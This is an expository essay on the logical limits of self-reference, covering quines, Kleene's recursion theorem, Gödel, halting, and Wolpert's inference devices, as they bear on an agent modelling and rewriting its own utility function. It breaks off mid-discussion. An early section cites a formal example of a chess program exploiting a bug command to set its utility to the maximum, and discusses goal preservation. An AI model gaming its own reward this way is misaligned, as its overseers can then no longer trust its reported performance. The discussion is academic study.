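# Can a system fully model and change its own utility function? What the limits of self-reference imply for agents

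## Utility functions, self-modification and four kinds of self-knowledge

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects. Theorists usually describe its aims with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the agent is a computer program, the rule may be in its own code, where the program can read and perhaps overwrite it. Several theorems of mathematical logic about self-reference bear on whether such a system can fully model and change its own utility function, but each settles a narrower question.

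### The red-ball program

Take a small program that controls a robot arm in a room of coloured balls:

```
1  utility(outcome) = number of red balls in the room
2  for each available action, list the possible outcomes and their probabilities
3  multiply each outcome's probability by its utility, and add up the results
4  take the action with the highest total
```

The available actions include moving things about the room. They also include editing the program, line 1 included.

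Line 3 computes expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* defines as a weighted average: EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o of an action A. Suppose the room holds 4 red balls, and a crate stands on a high shelf. If the arm pulls at the crate, there is a 0.3 chance that it comes down safely and adds 12 red balls, making 16, and a 0.7 chance that it slips and crushes 3, leaving 1. The program pulls at the crate because doing so has an expected utility of 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 1 = 5.5, while leaving it alone has 4.

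Suppose someone replaces line 1 with the square root of the number of red balls. More red balls still score higher, so the order of the outcomes is the same, but pulling now has an expected score of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9, against 2 for leaving the crate, so the program leaves the crate. Doubling the count would not have changed the program's preferences (11 against 8), and neither would multiplying by any other positive constant or adding a constant. So only some edits to line 1 change what the agent prefers.

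Few agents have a utility function that can be read as directly as this one's. Decision theorists infer a person's utility function from their choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if someone's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, those preferences track the expected value of some utility function, whether or not anything in the person's head corresponds to it. Philosophers still disagree about what that function is. According to *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, constructivists hold that preferences define the utility function, while some realists allow that a person might also have introspective access to it. On the constructivist view, an agent without a line 1 could learn its utility function only by studying its own preferences, and could change it only by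 coming to prefer different things.

A self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own program, including its utility function. The resulting agent is called its successor, as is any new agent that the first one builds. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the formal model closest to the red-ball program. In this model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it uses from the next step on. The agent can keep its utility function by choosing the one it already has. The paper's example is a chess program that plays by typing moves into a text interface and discovers that, because of a bug, the interface also accepts the command `setAgentUtility("return 1")`, which makes every outcome score the maximum. Although the program can type this command, the usual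 argument is that an agent would not want to if it judges the change by its present utility function. Theorists call this tendency goal preservation.

In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly. A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns an action. Everitt and colleagues found a first, small limit on full self-modification in this version, because the agent can't have an action "switch to policy p" for every possible policy p. If it did, there would be at least as many actions as policies. But policies are functions that return actions, and a counting argument of the kind Georg Cantor used for infinite sets shows that there are always more such functions than actions. Some policies must therefore lack a name the agent could use to select them. In practice this hardly limits the red-ball program, since it can still turn itself into any program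 that someone could write down and store on its machine.

### Agents inside and outside their environment

The arm can disturb line 1 because the computer that runs the program is in the same room as the balls. The red-ball program is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the environment it models and acts on. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe agents that are separate from their environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the entire game in his mind, and never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. She has no fixed channels for input and output, she is smaller than her world, she is made of the same sort of parts as everything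 else in it, and she can reason about herself and alter herself. The paper warns against treating these four features as separate problems. They are connected, since Emmy can alter herself because she has parts.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, is Alexei's mathematical counterpart. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI does not appear among its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. An AIXI controlling the robot arm might learn to expect a dark screen after the arm unplugs the computer, but it could not represent that it would have stopped computing.

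The obvious fix is to let the agent treat its own actions as more data, which might follow the same rules as everything it sees. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this fix and found that if an adversary chooses the actions, the agent's predictions can fail to converge, even in a world that just echoes each action back. A standard adjustment to the probabilities prevents this failure in deterministic worlds. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the action sequences that cause the failure.

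*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further in the same direction. It describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings, so they must predict their own actions as well as their future observations. If the true universe is among their hypotheses, their predictions converge on the truth. This is an advance on AIXI, though the universal version relies on idealised computing power that no physical agent has. Wyeth and Hutter remark that it is unclear how a related design, which also includes AIXI among its own hypotheses, treats recursive self-improvement. By 2025, theorists had workable mathematics for self-prediction but rather less for self-modification.

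### What "fully model itself" might mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and the red-ball program could satisfy some of them while failing others.

*Self-description* means that the system contains a complete description of itself. For the red-ball program, that is a copy of all four lines in a form that lines 2 and 3 can use. Quines (programs that print their own source) show that a program can do this without needing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. Demski and Garrabrant write that "An agent can't fit inside its own head," but they are referring to a model of the environment in every detail, including the running machine, which is much bigger than the program's text.

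A system with *self-prediction* can compute what it will do. Suppose the program has its own text and is asked whether the arm will be holding a red ball at noon tomorrow. The text and the inputs determine the answer, but working it out may take as long as waiting for noon. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to compute. A prediction can also interfere with what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

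Suppose next that before it touches a crate, the program searches for a proof that the shelf will hold, and acts on whatever it proves. Even a thousand correct proofs of this kind would not amount to *self-trust*, which is the more general ability to establish, by its own reasoning, that its conclusions are true. Löb's theorem severely limits this ability in agents that reason by proof.

The remaining claim is that the system can foresee and evaluate the effects of changing itself. Suppose the program considers replacing line 1 with a line that counts blue balls. It has to work out what its successor would do, which might well be to paint the 4 red balls blue. It then has to score the resulting room. The current line gives that room 0, while the new line gives it at least 4. Even perfect foresight would not determine which line the program should score with.

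A limit on one of these abilities doesn't necessarily limit the others. A person can predict that she will drink coffee tomorrow without a description of the neurons involved. A program can run a copy of itself for an hour and learn exactly what it would conclude without learning whether the conclusion is true. It can also judge some changes to itself without predicting any later action. For example, replacing a counting routine with one that returns the same counts in half the time is an improvement whatever the arm does afterwards.

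The four kinds of self-knowledge interact, sometimes awkwardly. On one standard definition, the expected utility of leaving the crate depends on the probability of each outcome *given* that the program leaves it, which is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of leaving it. If the program is already certain that it will pull, the denominator is 0 and the ratio is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant use this to show that an agent can know too much about its own behaviour for the ordinary formula to work. Weak self-trust also affects trust in successors, because an agent that cannot trust reasoning from its own axioms will struggle to trust a successor that reasons from the same ones.

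### Knowing the goal without knowing the move

A system that can read its utility function does not necessarily know what it will do. Suppose the red-ball program's room contains twenty crates, each of which shifts the others when it moves, so that the order of opening matters. The utility function in line 1 is still as short and readable as before, but there are now about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. At a billion orders a second, a program that checked each of them would take about 77 years to find the best one.

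Outside observers are in the same position with respect to a strong agent. The LessWrong article *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers knew that it would try to win, but they could not have known its exact moves in advance, since anyone who could do that could play as well as it did. The article then compares Deep Blue with a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, that draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's move in that position. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, yet the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue. Knowing Deep Blue's goal gives the observer information about the game's outcome that move-by-move forecasts leave out. A perfect reasoner would have no such gap, because it would already have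 computed every consequence of its forecasts.

An agent that plans to rely on a more capable successor needs this kind of knowledge. If the agent could predict each of the successor's moves, it would have little need for the successor.

### Axioms, proofs and the box

The sharpest results about self-trust concern agents that reason by proof in a formal system, which is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to recognise both the axioms and the correct uses of the rules. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction.

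The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property than consistency. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

PA's statements are only about numbers, but numbers can encode statements. If the symbol "0" has the number 1 and the symbol "=" has the number 2, the formula "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they can be numbered in a similar way. Since checking a proof is mechanical, PA can express the relation "x is the number of a proof of the statement with number y", much as it can express "x is divisible by y". The same method turns statements about what a computer program will output into statements of arithmetic, which makes PA relevant to agents.

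Logicians write □P for "some number codes a proof of P", or "P is provable" in a fixed system, which here is PA. This notation distinguishes two claims that ordinary speech often confuses. □P → P means "if P is provable, then P is true", and P → □P means "if P is true, then P is provable". When PA proves P, it can also prove □P, because it can check the proof. Everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* puts it, but it does not follow that PA can prove □P → P for every P. Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove □P → P exactly when it can prove P.

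Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. In box notation, if PA is consistent, then it does not prove ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

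The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that provability is always relative to a system. A statement that one system leaves open is trivially provable in another that adopts it as an axiom. Mathematicians can also prove the consistency of PA in ordinary set theory. The first theorem therefore does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, although readers often take it that way. The theorems also do not cover every formal system, since arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete.

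If the red-ball program reasons from PA, the first theorem means that its axioms leave open some questions about numbers and some about programs. The program can still hold a full copy of its own text. The second theorem bears on self-trust. It implies that the program cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot prove its own soundness either, because a sound system is always consistent. Consistency is also not enough for trust. If PA is given the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged system is still consistent, because PA cannot refute that axiom, but it proves a falsehood in one line.

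The missing consistency proof would not help the program much, though. An inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, including its own consistency, so a reasoner that already doubted its axioms would learn nothing from finding such a proof.

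## A program can contain a complete description of itself

### The regress objection

Gödel's theorems don't prevent the red-ball program from holding a full copy of its own text, but people often argue that no finite machine can model itself completely. A complete model of the program would have to include the model itself. The model would therefore contain a model of the model, which would contain another, and so on without end, and a finite machine has no room for an endless series.

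The computer scientist John Case, in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, illustrates the objection with a drawing of a machine M that contains a model of M, which contains a model of that model, and so on in an infinite regress. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) lists a similar "recursion problem" among the constraints on simulating a universe from within, since the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it.

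The argument's one true premise is that a finite text can't include a full copy of itself and anything else, because the copy alone would be as long as the whole. But the argument also assumes that the model has to be inside the system from the start, with every part spelled out. Case answers with a robot that has a transparent front and faces a mirror and a writing board. The robot looks in the mirror, copies its own mechanism onto the board, and can then run any computation on the copy. Because the model is on the board rather than in the mechanism, the robot has no inner model to copy.

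A program could read its own source code from the file that stores it, and a practical program probably would, but its description of itself would then depend on someone keeping that file accurate. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code without taking any input, does not need the file.

### One text, used twice

Here is a short quine in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
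print(s % s)
```

Line 1 stores a piece of text under the name `s`. Three marks in that text have special meanings. `\n` starts a new line, `%r` is a gap for something in quotation marks, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. Before anything goes into the gap, the stored text is therefore:

```
s = %r
print(s %% s)
```

In line 2, Python evaluates `s % s`, which fills the gap after `s =` in the stored text with a quoted copy of that text. This reproduces line 1. The double percent sign becomes a single one, which reproduces line 2. Python then prints the result, which matches the program character for character.

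The stored text describes the whole program except itself, and it has a gap where its own text belongs. Line 2 uses the stored text twice, once as instructions for laying out the program and once as data to fill the gap. The program doesn't need to store a separate description of that text, because it can produce one from the text itself.

A program can do more with its text than print it. The next one has a label for a utility function in line 1:

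```
utility = "number of red balls"
s = 'utility = "number of red balls"\ns = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(me.replace("red", "blue"))'
me = s % s
print(me.replace("red", "blue"))
```

Line 3 builds the complete text of the program and stores it as `me`. Line 4 prints that text with every "red" changed to "blue", so the output is a successor whose utility line refers to blue balls. The replacement also changes the command in line 4, so the successor's command replaces "blue" with "blue", which does nothing. The successor is therefore a plain quine, and every later generation will be identical to it.

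The utility line appears twice in this program, once in line 1 and once inside `s`. If someone changes red balls to blue in line 1 only, `me` will still contain the old line with red balls. A self-description of this kind stays correct only if whoever edits the program changes both copies.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene published a theorem that covers every use a program could make of its own text. In Case's form, for every program p that takes two inputs, there is a program e such that, for every input x,

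e(x) = p(e, x).

Here p is any computation one wants to perform on a self-description, and e, when used as an input, means the text of e. The equals sign means that both sides give the same output or both run forever.

The proof needs one tool, a procedure fix(a, b). It takes the text of a two-input program a and a value b, and writes a one-input program that runs a with b as its first input. This is easy to do by adding a line at the top that sets the first input to b. The construction then takes three steps:

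1. Write a program q(y, x) that computes fix(y, y) and then runs p on the inputs fix(y, y) and x.
2. Let e be fix(q, q).
3. Given x, e runs q with q as the first input and x as the second. By step 1, this runs p on fix(q, q) and x. But fix(q, q) is e, so e(x) = p(e, x).

In fix(q, q), the text of q is both the program to run and its input, just as `s` has two roles in `s % s`.

For the red-ball agent, let p be a program that takes the text of an agent and a proposed edit, finds the utility line in the text, estimates what the edited agent would do, and scores the result with that line. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program e that does all this with its own text. A program can therefore obtain its complete code, including its utility function, and compute with it. Its estimate of what the edited agent would do may still be poor, but a missing self-description would not be the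 cause.

Case gives a simpler application, a program that outputs 1 if its input is a perfect copy of itself and 0 otherwise. He also notes that in natural programming languages, the time needed to turn p into e is proportional to the length of p, and e takes little longer to run than p. Self-description doesn't expand what programs can compute, though. Some rather unnatural programming languages can compute everything computable even though Kleene's theorem fails in them.

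Kleene's theorem guarantees that a suitable e exists, but it does not give every existing program access to its own text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the same point about language models in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The theorem shows that self-describing and even self-simulating programs are possible, but whether a given language model is one depends on how it is built.

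Hartley Rogers proved a closely related theorem about changes to programs. If a mechanical rule turns each program into some program, then however drastic the rule is, at least one program behaves exactly the same after the change as before it. For instance, changing "red" to "blue" has no effect on the blue successor above.

### Von Neumann's automaton

In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked on a physical version of the problem, which was how a machine could build a complete copy of itself out of loose parts. Machines seemed to produce only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms have offspring as complex as they are, and sometimes more so.

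As Zhang and colleagues describe it, von Neumann's design has three working parts and a tape. The constructor, A, builds whatever machine a tape describes. The copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it. The controller, C, operates the other two in the right order. The tape describes A, B and C, but not itself. First B makes two copies of the tape. Then A follows one copy to build a new A, B and C. Finally C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it, and the new machine can then repeat the process.

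Von Neumann's design applies the quine's method to a machine made of physical parts. The tape does not describe itself, just as `s` has a gap where its own text belongs. A uses the tape as instructions, and B uses it as data. Living cells use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, calls von Neumann's proof essentially identical to Kleene's earlier one, which von Neumann did not cite.

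The description can be much bigger than the machine. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete implementation of von Neumann's self-copying machine in 1995, on a simulated grid of cells with slightly different rules from his. The machine's body has 6,329 cells, and the tape that holds its description has 145,315. The machine takes about 63 billion steps to copy itself once.

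Von Neumann also considered a machine with an extra part, D, that plays no role in reproduction. If the tape describes D, the offspring will have it too. Random damage to the description of A, B or C tends to make the offspring sterile. But a change to the description of D can produce a working machine with a new ability, which its own offspring inherit. A utility function could be part of D. A machine that altered the description of that function before copying the tape would keep its own utility function and give its successor a different one.

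Zhang and colleagues argue that this division into a working body and a description is unavoidable. In their formal model, they prove that any finite, self-contained program able to direct a complete modification of itself must have both parts.

### What the description leaves out

In the four-line program, `me` holds the program's text but not the state of the computer running it, which includes everything in memory and changes at every step. A machine with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, so recording which one it is in takes n bits. An exact running record of its own state would therefore fill the machine's whole memory, leaving no room for the balls and the crates or for the work of simulation.

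Wolpert assumes a universe that a computer could simulate, containing a computer whose memory can expand by any finite amount as often as necessary. For any future time, Kleene's theorem then guarantees a program that takes in the state of the computer's surroundings and calculates the state of the entire universe at that time, including the computer's own state.

The computer can work out exactly what it was doing at a given moment, but always after that moment has passed. If it had the answer for noon by noon, its memory at noon would consist of a description of the surroundings and a description of that same memory. The memory would then have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

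Wolpert also describes an easier version of the task, which he regards as a mild form of cheating. The computer only counts the passing steps until noon. Its own state at noon is then trivial to write down, so it just has to calculate its surroundings. This satisfies the theorem, but leaves the computer almost nothing to work out about itself.

Running a self-description can also bring the regress back. According to *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, if a machine built to run any description it receives is given its own, it starts an endless series of simulated machines, each simulating another. A limit on the number of steps prevents this. Suppose simulating one step takes ten real steps. In 1,000 steps, the machine can simulate the first 100 steps of its copy, and in those 100 steps the copy can simulate the first 10 steps of its own copy, so the series soon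 ends. But the machine's simulation of itself covers only the first tenth of its run.

Even a complete description leaves logical uncertainty about what follows from it. A program that searches for positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ and n greater than 2, and stops if it finds any, needs only a few lines and could easily be modified to print its own text. Yet mathematicians did not know whether it would ever stop until 1994, when Andrew Wiles completed a proof that no such numbers exist, as Pierre de Fermat had claimed in about 1637.

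Case distinguishes a low-level self-model, such as a wiring diagram or a program's text, from higher-level self-knowledge, such as a machine's knowledge that it computes a strictly increasing function. His human example of higher-level self-knowledge is "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time". He regards the low-level model as more basic because a machine that has one and a strong enough mathematical theory may be able to prove higher-level facts about itself. But no general method can predict what every program will do from its text.

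### Knowing one's code and knowing that one is truthful

A program that holds its own text may still not know that the text is its own, or that its conclusions are true. In 1985 the logician William Reinhardt analysed this with an idealised agent that knows arithmetic, knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and can reason about its own knowledge. The agent is a machine if some program lists everything it knows. "Knows" here means roughly "has on its list", so what the agent knows could be false, unlike knowledge in the ordinary sense. The agent is truthful if everything it knows is true, written K(P) → P for every P, where K(P) stands for "I know P".

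Reinhardt showed that no such machine can know both which program it is and that it is truthful. The following argument brings out the conflict. Suppose the machine knows that program e lists its knowledge. By coding statements as numbers, it can form the sentence G, "program e never lists G". Since it knows that e lists its own knowledge, it knows that G is equivalent to "I do not know G". It can then reason as follows:

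1. If I know G, then G is true, because I am truthful.
2. If G is true, then I do not know G.
3. Therefore I do not know G.
4. But that is equivalent to G, so G is true.

The machine knows every premise here, so it knows the conclusion, G. This contradicts step 3.

The argument needs both pieces of self-knowledge, so Reinhardt asked whether a machine could keep one of them and a weaker form of the other. What he called the strong mechanistic thesis is that the machine knows it is *some* program, without necessarily knowing which. If Wₑ is the set of things that program e lists, the two kinds of knowledge are:

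- knowing which program: ∃e K ∀x (K(P(x)) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)
- knowing that there is one: K ∃e ∀x (K(P(x)) ↔ x ∈ Wₑ)

The two statements differ only in the order of K and ∃e ("there is an e such that"). The difference is like that between knowing that somebody has the key and knowing who has it. A machine that knows only that such an e exists has no particular e to use in G.

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could have this weaker knowledge and also know that it was truthful. Timothy Carlson proved him right in 2000. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2013) explains that Carlson divided the machine's knowledge into levels and used sophisticated results about the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity.

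Samuel Alexander's *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) shows that a machine can instead know its own code if it doesn't know that it is truthful. For each number n, Alexander wrote down a set of axioms containing logic, arithmetic, some principles about knowledge, and the claim "program n lists what I know". The machine knows all these axioms, but none of them says that it is truthful. A mechanical procedure turns each n into a program that lists everything that follows from the axioms for n. By Kleene's theorem, there is some n for which program n lists exactly the same things. For that n, the claim "program n lists what I know" is true.

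Alexander then proved that the other axioms are also true, so everything this machine knows is true. It knows exactly which program it is, but it doesn't know that it is truthful. The sentence G for this machine is true, and the machine never lists it.

The conflict Reinhardt found concerns the program that generates the agent's knowledge. It gives no reason why a machine that knows it is truthful couldn't also know its exact utility function. But if Carlson's machine used Case's mirror to learn its full code, it could no longer know that it was truthful without contradiction. These agents are also extreme idealisations, since no physical machine knows everything that follows from what it knows.

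Alexander also reports that an infinite family of truthful machines can exist in which each knows the exact code of all the others and knows that the machines below it in a certain ordering are truthful. The ordering can't descend forever, at least if the machines know some basic facts about ordinals. This limits an agent that builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. If every machine in the line knew its successor's code and knew that the successor was truthful, the ordering would descend forever. So at some point the line must end, or the machines must know less about their successors.

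## Why a system cannot always predict its own behaviour

A program that has its own complete code can, given enough time, run a copy of itself and see what the copy does. This method can fail if the program then uses the result to decide what to do.

Suppose someone gives the red-ball program a predictor, which is a subroutine that takes the text of any program and forecasts which of two crates that program will pull. A mischievous programmer then replaces the usual decision rule with this one:

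```
1  forecast = predict(me)
2  if forecast = "left", pull the right crate
3  if forecast = "right", pull the left crate
```

Here `me` stands for the full text of the new program, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees it can obtain.

### What the contrary program proves

Suppose an arm is programmed to read a forecast of which of two crates it will pull, and then to pull the other one. The forecast will always be wrong. This applies to every predictor that always produces a forecast, because the argument assumes nothing about how the predictor works. It is a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a case that refers to the method being tested and does the opposite of the method's answer.

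A predictor that works by exact simulation avoids the mistake only because it never produces a forecast. Line 1 starts an endless series of simulations.

So no predictor is right about every system that can use its output, but this does not mean that any one system defeats every predictor. A second predictor could forecast this program perfectly by running `predict` on its text and reversing the answer. Someone could then write a different program to defeat the second predictor.

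A system can still be good at predicting itself. If lines 2 and 3 made the arm pull whichever crate the forecast named, every forecast would be correct. The original red-ball program, which never uses a forecast of its own choice, could be as predictable as a pocket calculator.

An agent that sees a forecast of its action and then does the opposite is harder to predict. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a predictor that must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper, and a voter who reads the slip and then votes for the other number. The predictor must make its prediction P equal the voter's action A, but the voter makes A = not-P. The predictor would therefore have to satisfy P = not-P, which is impossible however fast it is or however much information it has.

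Nothing in the story is random, though. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The voter will then choose 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can work this out beforehand. The predictor still can't write 1, because the voter would then choose 0. An observer outside the universe could correctly forecast 1, because nothing inside the universe could react to that forecast. So could a forecaster in the next room, if the voter could neither see the forecast nor work it out.

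Izolda Takács draws a much stronger conclusion from the paradox, that determinism contradicts itself. The example doesn't support this, because the laws of the imagined universe determine both the number on the slip and the vote, even though the two don't match.

An agent that predicts its own behaviour has the prediction in memory, so it could act against it, like a voter who reads a prediction of their vote and then votes the other way. But most agents have no reason to do this.

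### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing applied the same construction to the question of whether a program ever stops. Suppose a program `halts` could read the text of any program and always answer correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs `halts` on its own text, loops forever if the answer is "yes", and stops if the answer is "no". Either answer would be wrong, so `halts` can't exist. If a program does stop, running it will eventually show this, but waiting can't confirm that a program will never stop.

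Strictly, Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory and no new input must, within 2ⁿ steps, either stop or return to an earlier state and so loop forever. In principle, this means we can test whether any physical computer will stop by running it for that many steps. But for a machine with only 300 bits, the test could take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). The contrary program needs very little time. If a predictor always answers within an hour, its contrary program can finish soon after the hour is up.

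Henry Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to properties of their text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

If a checker could decide whether any given program ever outputs the word "blue", it could also be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program p stops, we could write a new program that runs p, discards p's output, and then outputs "blue". The new program outputs "blue" exactly when p stops, so checking it would show whether p stops. Rice showed that a similar argument works for every property of this kind.

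The trick depends on p being arbitrary. It could be the search for a counterexample to Fermat's claim, or something much harder to check. A checker that only has to deal with a narrower class of programs may never meet such a p. For instance, if a programming language allows only loops that repeat a number of times fixed in advance, every program in it stops. A checker can also reject whatever it can't verify, including some programs that would have been fine. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers of programming languages have long made this trade. Type systems restrict what programmers can write, and in return a machine can verify certain properties before the program runs.

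Suppose the robot arm has a paint sprayer, only one short routine can switch it on, and that routine always refuses when the target is red. A reader can then show, without predicting anything else about the program, that the sprayer will never be used on a red ball. Likewise, an agent that designs its own successor needs only a good successor that it can check, not a method for judging every possible program.

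### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a machine governed by classical physics could not fully predict its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments concern the information a predictor would need. If these two arguments are sound, a predictor can't describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself.

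Popper's other argument uses Gödel's second theorem. If someone asks the machine at noon whether the information it then holds is consistent, the machine will be unable to settle the question. Popper inferred that it also can't predict that morning whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could respond to every mathematical question with an error message. That response is predictable, so the argument doesn't identify a physical event that the machine must fail to predict.

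By 1957 Popper had a simpler version of the argument, aimed at theories that claim to predict the course of history. History depends on the growth of knowledge, and "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*). This is because anyone who could predict the new knowledge would already have it, as an article in Mises Wire explains.

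Popper's argument that we can't predict today what we will know only tomorrow assumes that the prediction states what the new knowledge is. A program that doesn't yet know the best order for opening its twenty crates can still predict that it will know the order by noon tomorrow. The argument also doesn't rule out a faster method that would give the program the order today, since the order would then no longer be something it knows only tomorrow. It does mean that an agent can't list the discoveries it has yet to make and take them into account now, which matters if one of those discoveries would change its plans.

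### Breuer's indistinguishable states

Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This limit doesn't depend on predicting the future or on the system acting contrary to a prediction.

Suppose a device with two bits of memory is in a room with one lamp. The device has 4 possible states and the lamp has 2, so the whole room has 8 if every combination is possible. The device must record anything it learns in its own state, but 4 states can't represent 8 different things. At least two states of the room therefore leave the device in the same state, and it can't tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the same explanation for classical systems, which is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of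 varying, than the whole.

The result assumes that the observer's conclusions depend only on its own state and that the whole system can vary in ways that this state does not capture. It holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not events are random. But it guarantees only that the observer will be unable to tell some states apart. The device can still use one of its bits to record whether the lamp is on, though it then cannot use that bit for anything else. The result also does not rule out a robot storing the exact text of its utility function.

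### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007) treated prediction, observation and memory together in *Physical limits of inference*. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no.

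The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in all histories with X = x,

Y = +1 exactly when Γ = γ.

Someone can set up the device to answer any question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?" and rely on the answer.

No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would need a setup that reliably answers the question "Is your answer to this question no?" If it answers yes, that is false because its answer isn't no, and if it answers no, that is false because its answer is no. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later restatement of the theory, describes such proofs as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

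A device can correctly answer the opposite question, "Is your answer to this question yes?", with either yes or no. So the result depends on Wolpert's requirement that a device be able to answer both questions. He defends it by noting that a scientist who has really observed something could answer any yes-or-no question about the result. That seems fair for an instrument observing the outside world, but it is a demanding test of whether a device can infer its own output.

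Wolpert also proved that if two devices are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other, at most one can infer the other. If both could, device 1 would have a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂, and device 2 would have a setup that guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁. Some history would contain both setups, and in it Y₁ would equal −Y₁, which is impossible because Y₁ is either +1 or −1. Two forecasters who can choose their methods independently therefore can't both be infallible about each other.

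These theorems do not depend on any assumptions about computing speed, chaos or quantum mechanics, and they apply to memories of the past as well as to predictions. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong to think that complete knowledge of the present would allow unerring prediction. The limit is again on universal devices, as Wolpert shows that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it.

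### A contrary experiment with one photon

Wani and colleagues turned Wolpert's limit into a design for a laboratory experiment. Their paper is a proposal and contains no new data.

The apparatus is a Mach–Zehnder interferometer. A beam splitter gives a single photon two possible paths, and a second beam splitter recombines them in front of two detectors. A phase shifter on one path delays the light wave by an angle φ. Under ideal conditions, the first detector clicks with probability cos²(φ/2) and the second with probability sin²(φ/2). Setting φ to 0 therefore makes the first detector click, and setting it to π (half a wavelength) makes the second do so.

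A controller holds a complete description of the experiment, including the predictor's own code. During the run it takes these steps:

1. It gives the description to the predictor, which must forecast by a fixed deadline which detector will click.
2. It sets φ to 0 if the forecast is the second detector, and to π if the forecast is the first.
3. The photon reaches the phase shifter, and the detector that the predictor did not name clicks.

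The photon must arrive after the phase has settled, so the time allowed for the prediction determines how long the photon's path must be. If the controller needs a microsecond, the photon would have to pass through a delay line of about 200 metres of optical fibre. A slow predictor would make the experiment impractical.

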